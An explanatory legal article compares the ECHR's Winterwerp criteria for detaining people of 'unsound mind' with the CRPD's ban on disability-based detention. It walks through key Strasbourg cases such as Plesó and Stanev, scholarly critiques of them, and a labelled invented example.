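# Detention on grounds of disability: the Winterwerp criteria and Article 14 of the UN disability convention

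## The two treaties and the bodies that interpret them

The European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) allows a state to detain someone because of a mental disorder, provided that the disorder is real, serious enough to warrant confinement and still present. The committee of experts that monitors the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (CRPD) interprets it as forbidding any detention based even partly on such a disorder.

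This detention usually takes the form of compulsory admission, which means placing a person in a psychiatric hospital or similar institution without their consent. Suppose a man stops sleeping, decides that his neighbours are poisoning his water and begins to threaten them. Doctors examine him and sign the papers that national law requires, and he may no longer leave the ward. The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the ECHR, is separate from the European Union. Its Committee of Ministers acknowledged in *Ending the detention of “socially maladjusted” persons* (2024) that every member state has a law permitting something of this kind. Every member state has also ratified the CRPD, according to the Parliamentary Assembly's opinion on the *Draft additional protocol to the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (2026). Psychiatric wards in these states are therefore subject to both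 treaties.

### Article 5 of the ECHR: a closed list

European governments signed the ECHR, in full the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* (1950), in Rome on 4 November 1950. Its Article 5 gives everyone a right to liberty and security, and then adds: "No one shall be deprived of his liberty save in the following cases". Six cases follow:

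- (a) detention after conviction by a court;
- (b) detention for disobeying a court order, or to make someone fulfil a legal obligation;
- (c) arrest on suspicion of an offence, or to prevent an offence or an escape;
- (d) detention of minors for educational supervision, or to bring them before an authority;
- (e) detention to stop the spread of infectious diseases, and detention of "persons of unsound mind, alcoholics or drug addicts or vagrants";
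- (f) detention to prevent unauthorised entry into the country, or with a view to deportation or extradition.

A government may detain someone only in one of the six cases listed in Article 5, and only by following a procedure laid down in national law. Article 5 permits detention in these cases but does not require it. Flynn (2016), in *Disability, Deprivation of Liberty and Human Rights Norms*, points out that a state which detains nobody as a person of unsound mind complies with Article 5, just as a state that has stopped detaining vagrants does.

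The rest of Article 5 sets out the rights of anyone the state detains, psychiatric patients as much as prisoners. The state must promptly tell them why they are being detained, in a language they understand. A court must decide speedily whether the detention is lawful and order release if it is not. Anyone detained in breach of the article has a right to compensation.

Article 5 concerns physical liberty, and it applies beyond cells and locked wards. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg (the Court) applies the treaty, and its Registry, which supports the judges, writes guides to its decisions. The guide to Article 5, updated in February 2025, divides a deprivation of liberty into an objective and a subjective element. The objective element is confinement to a particular restricted space for a length of time that is not negligible. The subjective element is the lack of valid consent.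 The use of handcuffs or locks is not decisive, and a protective motive does not take the measure outside Article 5. A care home that an elderly resident may not leave can count as a place of detention even if the staff mean well.

The ECHR does not define "unsound mind". English lunacy statutes had used the phrase since the nineteenth century, and it was still ordinary legal vocabulary in 1950. Council of Europe bodies have recently disagreed about its origin. The Parliamentary Assembly's recommendation *Ending the detention of “socially maladjusted” persons* (2024) described the wording of Article 5(1)(e) as "reportedly stemming from the eugenics movement". The Steering Committee for Human Rights rejected this in *CDDH comments on the Parliamentary Assembly Recommendation 2275(2024)* (2024). It answered that governments had drawn up the ECHR in response to Nazi crimes, that the drafting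 records contained nothing to support the claim, and that the Assembly's predecessor had approved the final draft in 1950 without any reservation about this provision. The Committee of Ministers agreed. The absence of such support in the records is decent evidence that the drafters had no eugenic purpose, and the Assembly's "reportedly" is weak support for the opposite view. The same absence is much weaker evidence about where the category came from, since drafters can adopt an old legal category without discussing its history.

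The Court interpreted the phrase in *Winterwerp v. the Netherlands* (1979), and the three conditions it set there, known as the Winterwerp criteria, still govern detention on this ground.

### Article 14 of the CRPD: an equality rule with a prohibition inside it

Article 14 of the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities*, by contrast, does not list permitted grounds for detention. It requires states to ensure that persons with disabilities enjoy liberty "on an equal basis with others", and that no one deprives them of it unlawfully or arbitrarily. The whole disagreement is over the final clause of Article 14(1)(b), under which having a disability "shall in no case justify" depriving someone of their liberty.

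Article 14 is an equality rule, so it allows a state to detain disabled people on the same terms as everyone else. A state may imprison a burglar who has schizophrenia as it would any other burglar, and it may quarantine a blind traveller with a dangerous infection as it would a sighted one. Article 14(2) entitles the detained person to the same legal guarantees as others and to reasonable accommodation. The CRPD uses this term for adjustments that a particular person needs and that do not impose a disproportionate burden, such as a sign-language interpreter at a deaf prisoner's hearing.

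The prohibition goes further than many equality rules, which forbid only differences of treatment that lack a good reason and so let a government defend a difference by supplying one. The ECHR's own ban on discrimination works this way. According to the Council of Europe's steering committee, different treatment is discrimination only if it has no objective and reasonable justification. The words "in no case" remove that defence where the existence of a disability is what justifies the detention. They do not settle whether disability still "justifies" a detention when the law also requires something else, such as a danger to others. Governments argued over this point during the drafting, and the monitoring committee has since taken the stricter view.

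(The ECHR's ban on discrimination also happens to be its Article 14, which invites confusion. It mentions sex, race, religion and several other grounds, and ends with "other status". Disability is not among the grounds it names. In fact no provision of the ECHR refers to disability explicitly, as the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on the case-law of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) observes in its volume on disabled people's rights, though the Court has often relied on the CRPD.)

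The UN disability convention is half a century younger than the European Convention on Human Rights. In December 2001 a UN General Assembly resolution set up an Ad Hoc Committee, open to all member states and observers, to consider proposals for a disability convention. The resolution asked for an approach that combined social development, human rights and non-discrimination, as the United Nations report accompanying the finished draft recalls. The committee held its eighth session in New York in August 2006, and the United Nations' *Draft Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* (2006) shows that drafters were still revising the wording that October. The General Assembly adopted the treaty on 13 December 2006, and it came into force on 3 May 2008.

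### Impairment, disability and two kinds of capacity

The CRPD uses "disability" in a different sense from the everyday one. In ordinary speech, and in many older laws, a disability is something wrong with a person's body or mind. On this medical view, a doctor identifies the problem, and help means curing or managing it, in an institution if necessary. If someone with a serious mental illness has no job and no home of their own, on this view the illness explains both.

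The social view places all or much of the problem in a person's surroundings rather than in the person. The CRPD adopts a version of this view in its preamble: "disability results from the interaction between persons with impairments and attitudinal and environmental barriers". An impairment is a physical, psychosocial, intellectual or sensory condition of a person. For someone with paralysed legs, a town hall with only stairs is a barrier. Hearing voices is also an impairment, and the barriers might be a landlord who evicts a tenant on learning of the diagnosis, or a health service that can offer a person in crisis only a hospital bed. The monitoring committee uses the term "psychosocial disability" for disability connected with a mental health condition.

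The CRPD treats disability as the result of both impairments and barriers, unlike the most radical form of the social view, which attributes it to barriers alone. The preamble recognises that some people need "more intensive support". The treaty adds that a person with an impairment holds every right that others hold, including the freedom to make their own choices, and that the state must supply the support that makes those rights usable.

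Under Article 1 of the UN disability convention, persons with disabilities "include" those with long-term impairments, so the term can also cover others, such as a student in the second week of a first psychotic episode. The monitoring committee also counts perceived impairments, so in its view the convention protects people who have been wrongly diagnosed as much as those correctly diagnosed.

The change of view matters a good deal for detention. Someone who holds the medical view will begin by asking a psychiatrist what is wrong with the person and how severe it is. On the CRPD's view, asking that question already singles the person out, and the first question should be what support is missing. Europe's institutions have not settled on either view. The Parliamentary Assembly wrote in January 2026 that the Council of Europe must fully integrate the CRPD's "paradigm shift" into its work.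 When the Council of Europe's steering committee was asked in 2024 about a worldwide shift that would rule out detention based on disability, it said only that it was aware of an ongoing debate.

Mental capacity and legal capacity are different, though lawyers in some countries use the terms almost interchangeably. Mental capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time. It varies between people, and in one person it can vary over a day. A woman with dementia may be able to decide what to eat but unable to weigh up the sale of her house. Legal capacity is the status the law gives someone as a holder of rights whose decisions have legal effect. If a court places the same woman under full guardianship, a contract she signs may have no legal effect, even if she fully understood it when she signed.

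Many legal systems remove a person's legal capacity when they find that the person lacks mental capacity. Article 12 of the CRPD gives disabled people the same legal capacity as everyone else "in all aspects of life". The UN committee that monitors the convention added in General Comment No. 1 (2014), its interpretation of that article, that an impairment must never be a ground for denying legal capacity. The Strasbourg institutions do not go so far, but they also distinguish legal capacity from mental capacity. According to the European Court of Human Rights guide, a person without legal capacity may still be able to understand a situation and consent to it. The distinction matters for detention because, where a guardian's signature replaces a person's own, an admission may count as voluntary under national law even though the patient objected from the start.

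### The Court

The Court has one judge for each state that is party to the ECHR. Each state nominates three candidates, and the Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments, elects one of them for a single nine-year term. Candidates must be qualified for high judicial office or be legal scholars of recognised competence. A single judge can reject a plainly inadmissible case, committees of three decide cases where the law is well established, and Chambers of seven hear the rest. A Grand Chamber of seventeen takes the few that raise a serious question about what the treaty means.

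Anyone who claims to be the victim of a violation may apply to the European Court of Human Rights. They must first use the remedies available under national law, then apply within four months of the final national decision. These rules could easily prevent people in psychiatric institutions from applying, especially where a guardian controls their legal affairs, and the Court has loosened them. According to the Court's guide on disability, an applicant does not need a guardian's consent, even if national law requires it. In exceptional circumstances, a relative or an association can apply on behalf of a person who is unable to.

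Article 46 of the ECHR binds states to comply with the Court's final judgments in cases to which they are parties. If the Court finds a violation, it can award money, and the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, supervises how the state carries out the judgment. If the Committee considers that a state is refusing to comply, it can send the matter back to the Court by a two-thirds majority. A judgment against Bulgaria formally binds only Bulgaria, but other governments take note because the Court generally decides similar cases in the same way.

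### The Committee

The Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (the Committee) has 18 members. Article 34 of the CRPD provided for twelve at first and six more once another sixty states had joined. States nominate and elect members for four-year terms, but members serve in their personal capacity. They need recognised competence and experience in the field, though this need not be legal expertise, and under the treaty states should take account of the participation of experts with disabilities. *Towards Inclusive Equality* (2024), a review of the Committee's first ten years, dates its establishment to October 2008.

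The Committee's main instrument is the country review, which every state that ratifies the CRPD must undergo, whether or not anyone has complained. The state sends a report within two years of joining and every four years after that. The Committee, which meets twice a year in Geneva, replies with a list of questions and ends the review by publishing its criticisms and recommendations, called "concluding observations". ESCWA's *International Monitoring Requirements under the CRPD*, a guide from the UN's regional commission for Western Asia, also lists writing general comments among the Committee's functions. These explain to all states how the Committee understands a provision.

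Individuals can complain to the Committee only about states that have accepted a second treaty, the United Nations' *Optional Protocol to the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* (2007). The UK government's *Optional Protocol to the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* (2010) records, for instance, that the United Kingdom ratified it in August 2009. As in Strasbourg, the person must normally try the national courts first. The state has six months to answer the complaint, and the Committee can meanwhile ask it to take interim measures if the complainant risks irreparable harm. The Committee then sends both sides its "suggestions and recommendations, if any". The Optional Protocol also lets the Committee open an inquiry when it receives reliable information about grave or systematic violations, unless the state has opted out of that procedure. An inquiry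 can include a visit to the country only if the state consents.

The Optional Protocol has no equivalent to Article 46 of the ECHR. The CRPD, including Article 14, binds the states that ratified it, but the Committee's interpretation of Article 14 does not bind them as a judgment would, and no body of ministers supervises their compliance with it.

A person in detention will usually have to choose between the Court and the Committee. The ECHR bars the Court from hearing substantially the same matter already submitted to another international procedure, unless there is relevant new information. The Optional Protocol bars the Committee from considering a matter that another international body has examined or is examining. A patient who challenges a compulsory admission before the Court and loses cannot then bring the same complaint to the Committee, so the two bodies have little occasion to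 rule on the same detention.

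## Testing a detention against the Winterwerp criteria

### Whether there is a detention at all

The Winterwerp criteria protect only people whom the state has deprived of liberty, and hospitals and care homes often class residents as voluntary even when they could not leave. Assessing a case therefore has to begin with how the person lives from day to day. According to the European Court of Human Rights guide on disability, the relevant factors are the type of restriction, its duration, its effects and how staff apply it. Even a short stay can count, as the Court found in the case of a man held for twenty-four hours in a Romanian hospital, where staff took his belongings, sedated him against his will and locked him in a room with barred windows. The Court has also held that a patient on an open ward can still be in detention even if he can walk in the grounds without an escort.

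In *Stanev v. Bulgaria* (2012), the Court's Grand Chamber applied this approach to a social care home. A state official acting as Stanev's guardian had asked for the placement. Stanev could go out with permission, but the managers decided when and where he went, kept his identity papers and ran his finances. The Court found that Bulgaria had deprived him of his liberty because he was not free to leave when he wished.

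Institutions more often dispute the second half of the definition, the lack of valid consent. H.L., an autistic man in England, lacked the mental capacity to decide about his own care. The Legal Action Group's *HL v United Kingdom* recounts that he had lived with paid carers for about three years when he became distressed at a day centre and ended up in hospital. The hospital kept him there and for a time would not let the carers visit. He never tried to leave. In *H.L. v. the United Kingdom* (2004) the Court held that the hospital had still detained him, because liberty is too important for a person to lose its protection merely by giving himself up. It also found the detention unlawful because of the missing procedure. The Council of Europe's *H.L. v. the United Kingdom* quotes the Court as finding "striking the lack of any fixed procedural rules" for admitting compliant patients who cannot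 consent.

Another person cannot supply the missing consent either. In *Sýkora v. the Czech Republic* (2012), a guardian who had never met the patient agreed to his stay in a psychiatric hospital. The authorities treated this as the patient's own consent, so he lost the safeguards that Czech law gives to involuntary patients. Fiala-Butora (2024), in *The influence of the convention on the rights of persons with disabilities*, reads the judgment as extending *H.L.* and confirming *Stanev*. The Court has reached the same result where a mother consented for her adult daughter. A patient who signed in willingly and later tries to escape has withdrawn consent. The Court also disregards a signature that officials obtained by misleading the patient about why he was going to hospital.

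The state must also bear some responsibility for the confinement. It is clearly responsible when its officials arrange the placement or run the institution. In *Storck v. Germany* (2005), the Court also found a violation because the authorities had failed to supervise a private clinic that was holding a woman against her will.

In the United Kingdom the law on this preliminary point changed on 2 June 2026. Since 2014 courts there had used the "acid test" from the Supreme Court's *Cheshire West* decision, checking whether a person was under continuous supervision and not free to leave. Seven Supreme Court judges unanimously overruled that decision, as Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* (2026) reports. Judges must now look at the type, duration, effects and context of the restrictions, according to the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Supreme Court overrules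 Cheshire West* (2026). *AGNI [2026] UKSC 16* (2026), a note sent to judges the same day, told them they could no longer follow *Cheshire West*.

According to 39 Essex Chambers, a set of barristers, the UK Supreme Court also held that someone without the mental capacity to decide where to live can still give consent that takes the arrangement outside Article 5. Three charities that had intervened in the case called the result "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", as quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*.

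The new list of factors closely follows the wording of the European Court of Human Rights. The ruling on consent is harder to reconcile with *H.L.*, which the Court's guide cites for the rule that only a person with the mental capacity to consent to such circumstances can validly do so. The Court allows that people who lack only *legal* capacity may be able to consent, but the people affected by the UK ruling lack the *mental* capacity to make this decision. Nobody can appeal, because the case did not decide any individual's rights. The conflict will last until someone living under such an arrangement takes a case to the Court.

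### Frits Winterwerp's case

Frits Winterwerp was a married Dutchman with several children who had apparently suffered severe brain damage in an accident. In 1967 he spent some months in a psychiatric hospital as a voluntary patient. In May 1968 he stole documents from the local registry office in Amersfoort. The police detained him and later found him lying naked on a bed in his cell. The mayor then sent him to a psychiatric hospital under an emergency power in an 1884 statute, which required prior medical advice only if circumstances permitted.

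After about six weeks his wife applied for a court order. A general practitioner who had just met him described him as "a schizophrene, suffering from imaginary and Utopian ideas" and advised against leaving him at large for the time being. The District Court made the order on the day she applied, without hearing Winterwerp or consulting an expert. Other courts renewed it every year, relying on reports from the doctors treating him. One of these reports listed a "quarrelsome and scheming nature" among his symptoms. According to the records, he also travelled abroad with the family savings, and consular officials had to bring him home penniless. At least four times between 1974 and 1978 the hospital let him live outside on trial, and each time he had to return. The reasons included abandoned treatment, filthy lodgings and a window he had broken in Germany.

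Nobody notified Winterwerp of the court proceedings or gave him a chance to speak in them. He asked for his release four times, saying that he was not deranged and was not a danger to anyone. A court heard the first request and dismissed it. The public prosecutor rejected the other three as hopeless without referring them to a court. Under the statute under which he was detained, Winterwerp had also automatically lost control of his property when he entered the hospital.

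In *Winterwerp v. the Netherlands* (1979), seven judges unanimously found no breach of Article 5(1), the issue for which people now remember the case. They declined to define "unsound mind" because its meaning changes as psychiatry and public attitudes change, but they ruled out detaining people simply because their views or behaviour depart from a society's norms. Paragraph 39 of the judgment sets out when detention for unsoundness of mind is lawful. The detention must comply with national law and must not be arbitrary. Except in an emergency, the authorities must have reliably shown the person to be of unsound mind by establishing a true mental disorder through "objective medical expertise". The disorder must be "of a kind or degree warranting compulsory confinement", and the confinement remains valid only as long as the disorder persists.

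The judges thought that Winterwerp's medical records met these conditions. They were somewhat hesitant about the six weeks of emergency confinement, but did not consider the period so excessive that the detention was unlawful.

Winterwerp won on procedural grounds. The Dutch courts had neither heard him nor let anyone speak for him, which breached his right to a court review under Article 5(4). The European Court of Human Rights held that mental illness may change how a person exercises this right but cannot justify taking away its essence. The automatic loss of his property rights breached the right to a fair hearing in Article 6(1). In 1981 the two sides reached a settlement that gave Winterwerp a place in a hostel as a free man. The judgment that set the criteria upheld the detention itself, which had lasted about ten years and rested on brief reports from treating doctors, though later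 judgments have required a good deal more than such reports.

### Medical proof of a true disorder

To meet the first criterion, the authorities need an opinion from a medical expert. A judge's own impression, a relative's account or a police report is not enough. The disorder must also be serious enough to need treatment in an institution for psychiatric patients. "Unsound mind" has its own meaning under the ECHR, so a classification under national law is not decisive. The expert does not always have to reach an exact diagnosis. In one Dutch case, the man refused every examination and the psychiatrists and psychologists could not agree on a diagnosis, but the Court accepted that the national judges could infer a genuine disorder from the information they had.

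Who must give the opinion depends on the person's history. The European Court of Human Rights guide says that national authorities are usually better placed than the Court to judge an expert's qualifications, with two exceptions. If the person has no history of mental disorder, a psychiatrist must carry out the first assessment. If trust between a patient and the hospital has broken down, the opinion supporting continued detention must come from outside the hospital. A patient who has never challenged the diagnosis, the treatment or the staff's impartiality cannot insist on an outside opinion.

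National practice on this minimum requirement varies. A survey that Hungary submitted to the Court, based on 2002 research in the then fifteen EU states, found that most required more than one expert, while Belgium, Denmark and the Netherlands required only one. Several states allowed doctors without psychiatric training to make the initial assessment, even in routine cases.

The opinion must describe the person's present condition. The Court has set no fixed age limit for reports, but it has held that a report a year and a half old cannot justify a detention by itself. *Ruiz Rivera v. Switzerland* (2014) concerned a man kept in detention on the basis of an old report. He had killed his wife. In 1995 a psychiatrist diagnosed acute paranoid schizophrenia, and a court found him not responsible and sent him to the psychiatric wing of a prison (case summary, *Riviera v Switzerland*). A second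 report, in 2001, described his disorder as little changed. The Swiss authorities relied on that second report to continue the detention in 2004 (Gledhill 2015, *Ruiz Rivera v Switzerland*). They refused his requests for a new report and for a hearing.

In *Ruiz Rivera c. Suisse* (2014), the Court held by four votes to three that Switzerland had breached the right to a proper review under Article 5(4). It saw no need to examine whether the detention itself was lawful under Article 5(1), so the ruling is narrower than lawyers sometimes assume. *Kadusic v. Switzerland* (2018) is the stronger authority on old evidence. There the Court held that Switzerland had breached Article 5(1) itself by placing a convicted prisoner in psychiatric detention beyond his original sentence, using outdated assessments and without transferring him to suitable premises.

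A recent report can still contain too little evidence. The Court will not choose between competing psychiatric opinions, and it normally intervenes only if national judges reached arbitrary or unscientific conclusions. But it does check whether those judges had enough evidence. In *Plesó v. Hungary* (2012), it doubted an opinion that an expert had formed in about forty minutes during a break in the court hearing.

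In an emergency the authorities may detain someone first and get the medical opinion immediately afterwards. The police may take a violent man to hospital at night without first finding a psychiatrist, and the Court defers more readily to decisions made in such conditions. Medical evidence is still required, and officials who have been discussing a case for months cannot rely on the exception. The six weeks that the Court tolerated for a detention in 1968 are a poor guide to what it would accept today, because it now looks closely at the timing of medical evidence.

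### What makes a disorder serious enough

The second criterion is usually the decisive one in a disputed case, since many people have a mental disorder but very few of them need to be in a locked ward. The Court accepts confinement where the person needs treatment to cure or relieve the condition, or supervision to prevent harm to themselves or others.

Danger to others is the most familiar ground. National judges usually have to assess the danger both at the time of the order and in the future. The person need not have committed a crime, or may have committed only a minor one, but there must be evidence of a present risk. The Court found one man's continued confinement in Macedonia manifestly disproportionate because there was no objective sign that he threatened anyone, and nothing before the national courts suggested he would offend again. To detain offenders after their sentence, a practice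 the Court examined in *Ilnseher v. Germany* (2018), the authorities must show a high risk of another serious offence.

A dangerous person may be confined even if their disorder cannot be treated. *Hutchison Reid v. the United Kingdom* (2003) concerned a man with a criminal conviction and a history of sexual reoffending, whose disorder did not respond to treatment. The Court held that Article 5(1)(e) does not require a treatable disorder, because a person may need control and supervision as well as therapy. Bartlett (2012), in *A Mental Disorder of a kind or degree warranting confinement*, points out that this is less demanding than the Committee of Ministers' 2004 recommendation, under which detention should have a therapeutic purpose in addition to a finding of danger. *Hutchison Reid* therefore allows psychiatric hospitals to be used for the preventive detention of some patients. More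 recent judgments soften this by requiring the state to offer suitable therapy, which is assessed when the detention is reviewed after admission.

Danger to oneself ranges from a person who will probably die within days without help to one whose doctors expect them to get slowly worse. The Court accepted serious self-neglect as sufficient in *D.D. v. Lithuania* (2012), where the woman could not live alone or look after herself. She did not understand the value of money, did not clean her flat and wandered about hungry, and she had a long record of serious mental health problems. But a person who cannot cope alone may need help at home more than hospital care, and in *Stanev* the Court warned that a need for housing and social assistance must not lead automatically to confinement.

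*Plesó* is the most detailed ruling on slow deterioration. Tamás Plesó, a man in his early thirties, had dropped out of university and lived on money from his mother and grandmother. His mother told her own psychiatrist that he wandered about town and had no friends. He would not use a microwave oven because he feared radiation, and he ran up large water bills through "ritual bathing" (the judgment's phrase). When he met the psychiatrist, he spoke of becoming mayor of Budapest, and she concluded that he was psychotic. After he stopped seeing her, the psychiatrist asked a court to order hospital treatment.

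The court's expert found that Plesó had schizophrenia with grandiose delusions. She believed that his health would decline without treatment, but suggested waiting six months to see how he got on. The judge replied that Hungarian law did not allow this, and in December 2007 the court ordered Plesó's admission. He did not enter hospital until late March, a delay that is hard to reconcile with any pressing danger.

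In Strasbourg the Hungarian government argued that a need for treatment was enough by itself. The Court was willing to assume that Plesó was of unsound mind, but found the detention unlawful on the second criterion. Nobody disputed that he posed no imminent danger to others or to his own life, which left only a medical prediction that his health would get worse. The Court held that in that situation the authorities must balance society's duty to provide care against the individual's right to refuse it, which the judgment calls the "right to be ill".

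The Hungarian courts had treated Plesó's refusal of hospital as proof that he lacked insight into his illness. They inferred from this that he would neglect his health, and held that the risk to his health justified overriding his refusal. The Court rejected this reasoning as circular. If refusing admission counts as a symptom, anyone who refuses qualifies for compulsory admission. The Court also held that his unconventional way of life was not a ground for detention, and awarded him 10,000 euros.

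Under this reasoning, a doctor can still conclude that a patient lacks insight, but the evidence must come from what the patient believes and how they reason, not from the mere fact that they refused. For example, a man who says he does not need food because he is already dead has shown something about his judgment beyond his disagreement with the doctor.

### Whether something milder would do

Since 2000 the Court has also held that the authorities may detain someone only after considering less severe measures and finding them insufficient. Paragraph 39 of *Winterwerp* does not mention this requirement. *Plesó* states it strongly for involuntary hospital treatment, which must be a last resort, must bring "true health benefits" and must not impose a disproportionate burden on the patient.

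The Hungarian courts had not looked closely at whether Plesó had rational reasons for refusing. They had not asked what treatment he would receive in hospital or how much it would help, and they had not seriously considered outpatient care or a period of observation. Plesó said that he would have welcomed social counselling and help finding work, but that nobody had offered him either. He also objected to treatment at the centre where his mother's psychiatrist worked, because he saw her as a party to the family quarrel. A court that took the requirement seriously would ask which alternatives staff had offered, how the patient had responded and why each had failed or could not work.

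The Court would also consider the patient's wishes. Under *Stanev*, protective measures should reflect the wishes of people who can express them, and the Court examines with particular care a measure that authorities take without consulting the person. In *Plesó*, the Court regretted that the Hungarian courts had given no weight to the refusal of a man who still had full legal capacity.

It is less clear how far this rule reaches where a state has few alternatives to offer. In the 2002 survey, the laws of only four of the fifteen countries mentioned compulsory outpatient treatment as an alternative to hospital. In *Plesó*, the Court noted that Hungarian law had no provision for postponing the decision, but still ruled against the detention. This suggests that a government cannot justify a detention by pointing to gaps in its own legislation. The judgment gives weaker support to the claim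 that a government must pay for home visits or crisis housing before it may detain anyone, and it contains no such order.

### Whether the disorder persists

Under the third criterion, psychiatric detention may continue only while the disorder persists and remains serious enough to justify it. The authorities must prove the disorder as it exists on the day of the order, and must then take account of any change. A patient who recovers is entitled to leave, even if the order has months left to run. According to the European Court of Human Rights guide, a continuing need for psychiatric supervision does not in itself justify continued detention, since doctors can often supervise a patient who lives at home.

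Plesó's release illustrates the criterion. About four weeks after his admission, another expert told a Hungarian court that he still had schizophrenia with residual symptoms, but that his condition had improved, he presented no direct danger and he was willing to accept treatment voluntarily. The court ordered his release despite the diagnosis.

A detention order can also expire before a judge renews it. The Court then considers what safeguards existed during the gap, as well as how quickly the national courts closed it. It accepted gaps of two weeks in *Winterwerp* and about a month in another Dutch case, but not twenty-seven days in Germany, where clear safeguards were missing, or eighty-two days in the Netherlands. A separate requirement governs how often a court must review a detention once the person is in hospital.

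### What the Court has left open

A national judge can learn more from these decisions about evidence and procedure than about which people should be in hospital against their will. Bartlett, a professor of mental health law at Nottingham, considers this the main weakness of the case law. The Court has said that a disorder must warrant confinement and has approved treatment and danger as reasons, but he finds this standard far from convincing. He compares it to a criminal statute that punished "severe naughtiness" and left the police to decide what was naughty, when it became severe and how long the offender stayed in prison. Doctors acting in good faith may still treat similar patients differently, and judges cannot check their decisions properly without knowing what the doctors had to prove.

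Bartlett finds the usual grounds for detention vague or doubtful in principle. A law based on the need for treatment has to specify how serious the illness must be and how effective the treatment, and he doubts that anyone can draft this precisely. "Danger to self or others" combines two different justifications, paternalism and public safety. He asks why people who understand a risk to themselves may not take it. A test of mental capacity might answer that question, but a test of whether patients appreciate the consequences of a choice can turn into a test of whether they agree with the psychiatrist.

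Fiala-Butora also complains that the Court has found violations in dozens of cases because national authorities applied their own criteria badly, but has never rejected one of the justifications in national law, not even one as loose as a risk that the patient's condition will deteriorate. He adds that it has never questioned or overruled medical expertise. Fiala-Butora was Plesó's lawyer in Strasbourg, so he has a stake in how far the Court should go, but he also knows this case law from practice.

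*Winterwerp* supports the complaint. The Dutch statute required only that hospital treatment be "necessary or desirable", which would cover a very large number of patients. The Court accepted it because Dutch judges in practice confined only people who were an actual danger to themselves or others. *Plesó* supports it less well. There the Court criticised the national rule as well as its application, because Hungarian case law left the meaning of "significant danger" in a "legal vacuum". It also said that it hesitated to accept the expert's opinion. But it did not hold that predicted deterioration can never be a ground for detention, and Fiala-Butora is right on that central point.

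The Court answers that states have a margin of appreciation, or some freedom to judge how to apply the treaty. National authorities see the patient and the witnesses, and European countries disagree about the proper grounds for detention. In the survey that Hungary submitted, Italy and Spain did not use danger as a criterion. Austria, Belgium and Germany were among the states that required a serious threat of harm. Many others, including France, Ireland and the United Kingdom, accepted either danger or a need for treatment. If the Court chose one of these models, it would condemn the mental health laws of much of the continent. Bartlett himself accepts that states should be free to write their own laws.

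That is a decent reason for not imposing a single ground, but a much weaker excuse for vague ones. The Court could let each state choose between danger and treatment and still require the statute to specify what the doctor must find. Bartlett points to Ontario, whose law requires that the person has, for example, threatened or attempted to hurt themselves, behaved violently or shown a lack of competence to care for themselves, and that the disorder is likely to result in serious bodily harm or serious physical impairment. A judge can tell whether those conditions are met, even if one thinks them too wide or too narrow. In *Plesó*, the Court took a step in this direction when it declared that the national margin in this field is not wide.

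### An invented case

In this invented case, a woman of 34 lives alone in a rented flat. A psychiatrist diagnosed her with schizophrenia when she was 26, and she took antipsychotic medication until five months ago. Since then she has lost eight kilograms. Her general practitioner finds her thin but in no immediate physical danger. She has threatened no one and has not spoken of harming herself. When a psychiatrist visits and proposes a hospital stay, she refuses. She says that the drug made her too drowsy to work and that her last admission frightened her. She knows that her doctors expect a relapse, and she would accept a nurse's visits at home. National law allows compulsory admission when a mental disorder puts a person's health at significant risk. The psychiatrist applies for an order, a judge grants it, and an ambulance takes her to a closed ward.

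She is plainly in detention, since she cannot leave and has said no. The first criterion is probably met if the psychiatrist examined her recently and described her present condition. The diagnosis from eight years ago would not be enough on its own. The emergency exception does not apply, because her doctors have watched the problem develop over months and had time to obtain a full report.

This detention is unlawful under the Winterwerp criteria as the Court now applies them, because it fails the second criterion. She is no danger to others, so only the risk to her own health could justify detaining her. Her weight loss is a warning sign that a judge may not dismiss as a matter of lifestyle. But her doctor sees no immediate danger, so the case for detention rests on a prediction that she will deteriorate, as in *Plesó*. The judge would then have to weigh her reasons for refusing treatment.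 They concern side effects and past experience, and many patients with physical illnesses refuse treatment for similar reasons. Her refusal alone cannot prove that she lacks insight. No one has tried the milder measures available, such as the home visits she has offered to accept, regular weighing or a different drug at a lower dose.

This is a closer case than Plesó's. He had never had psychiatric treatment, whereas this woman has an established diagnosis and an earlier admission, and is already physically affected. The government would cite *D.D. v. Lithuania*, where hunger and self-neglect helped justify confinement, but the woman in that case could not look after herself. Here, nobody has yet found out why the woman has stopped eating properly, and nothing shows that she is unable to care for herself.

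The detention would very probably be lawful if she had stopped eating because she believed her food was poisoned, had then turned the nurse away, and was now so weak that her life was at risk. Her ability to give coherent reasons would not make it unlawful. The Court has never made a lack of mental capacity a condition of detention under Article 5(1)(e), so a state may confine a person who understands the decision and refuses, if the disorder is serious enough and nothing milder will work.

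## Checking place, treatment and review after admission

A detention that met the Winterwerp criteria at admission can become unlawful later, even if the patient is still as ill. The Court also looks at where the authorities hold the patient, what care they offer, and whether the patient can get a judge to reconsider the case. It has been slower to say what staff may do to a patient who refuses medication.

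### A place that suits the purpose

The Court set the basic rule about place in *Ashingdane v. the United Kingdom* (1985). A state may detain someone as a mental health patient only in a hospital, clinic or other appropriate institution. Ashingdane's doctors thought he was ready to move from a high-security hospital to an ordinary one, but an industrial dispute delayed the transfer by nineteen months. The Court found no violation, since he was still in a hospital and the authorities had tried to solve the problem. It repeated its view from *Winterwerp* that Article 5(1)(e) does not, in principle, give patients a right to suitable treatment.

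The words "in principle" left room for exceptions, and the Court found one in *Aerts v. Belgium* (1998). Belgium had kept Aerts in the psychiatric wing of a prison, without regular medical attention or a therapeutic environment. The Court held that his detention was unlawful because this lack of treatment had upset the proper relationship between its aim and its conditions. It later ruled the same way in a series of cases about people who waited for years in Belgian prison wings because outside hospitals were full or would not take them.

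A shortage of beds can excuse a short wait for a hospital place. In a Polish case, the Court found that two months and twenty-five days in an ordinary detention centre was too long, given the harm to the man's health. In *M.A. v. Latvia* (2025), it found a breach of Article 5(1) because Latvia had held a mentally ill woman in ordinary prison facilities after a court ordered her placement in a general psychiatric hospital.

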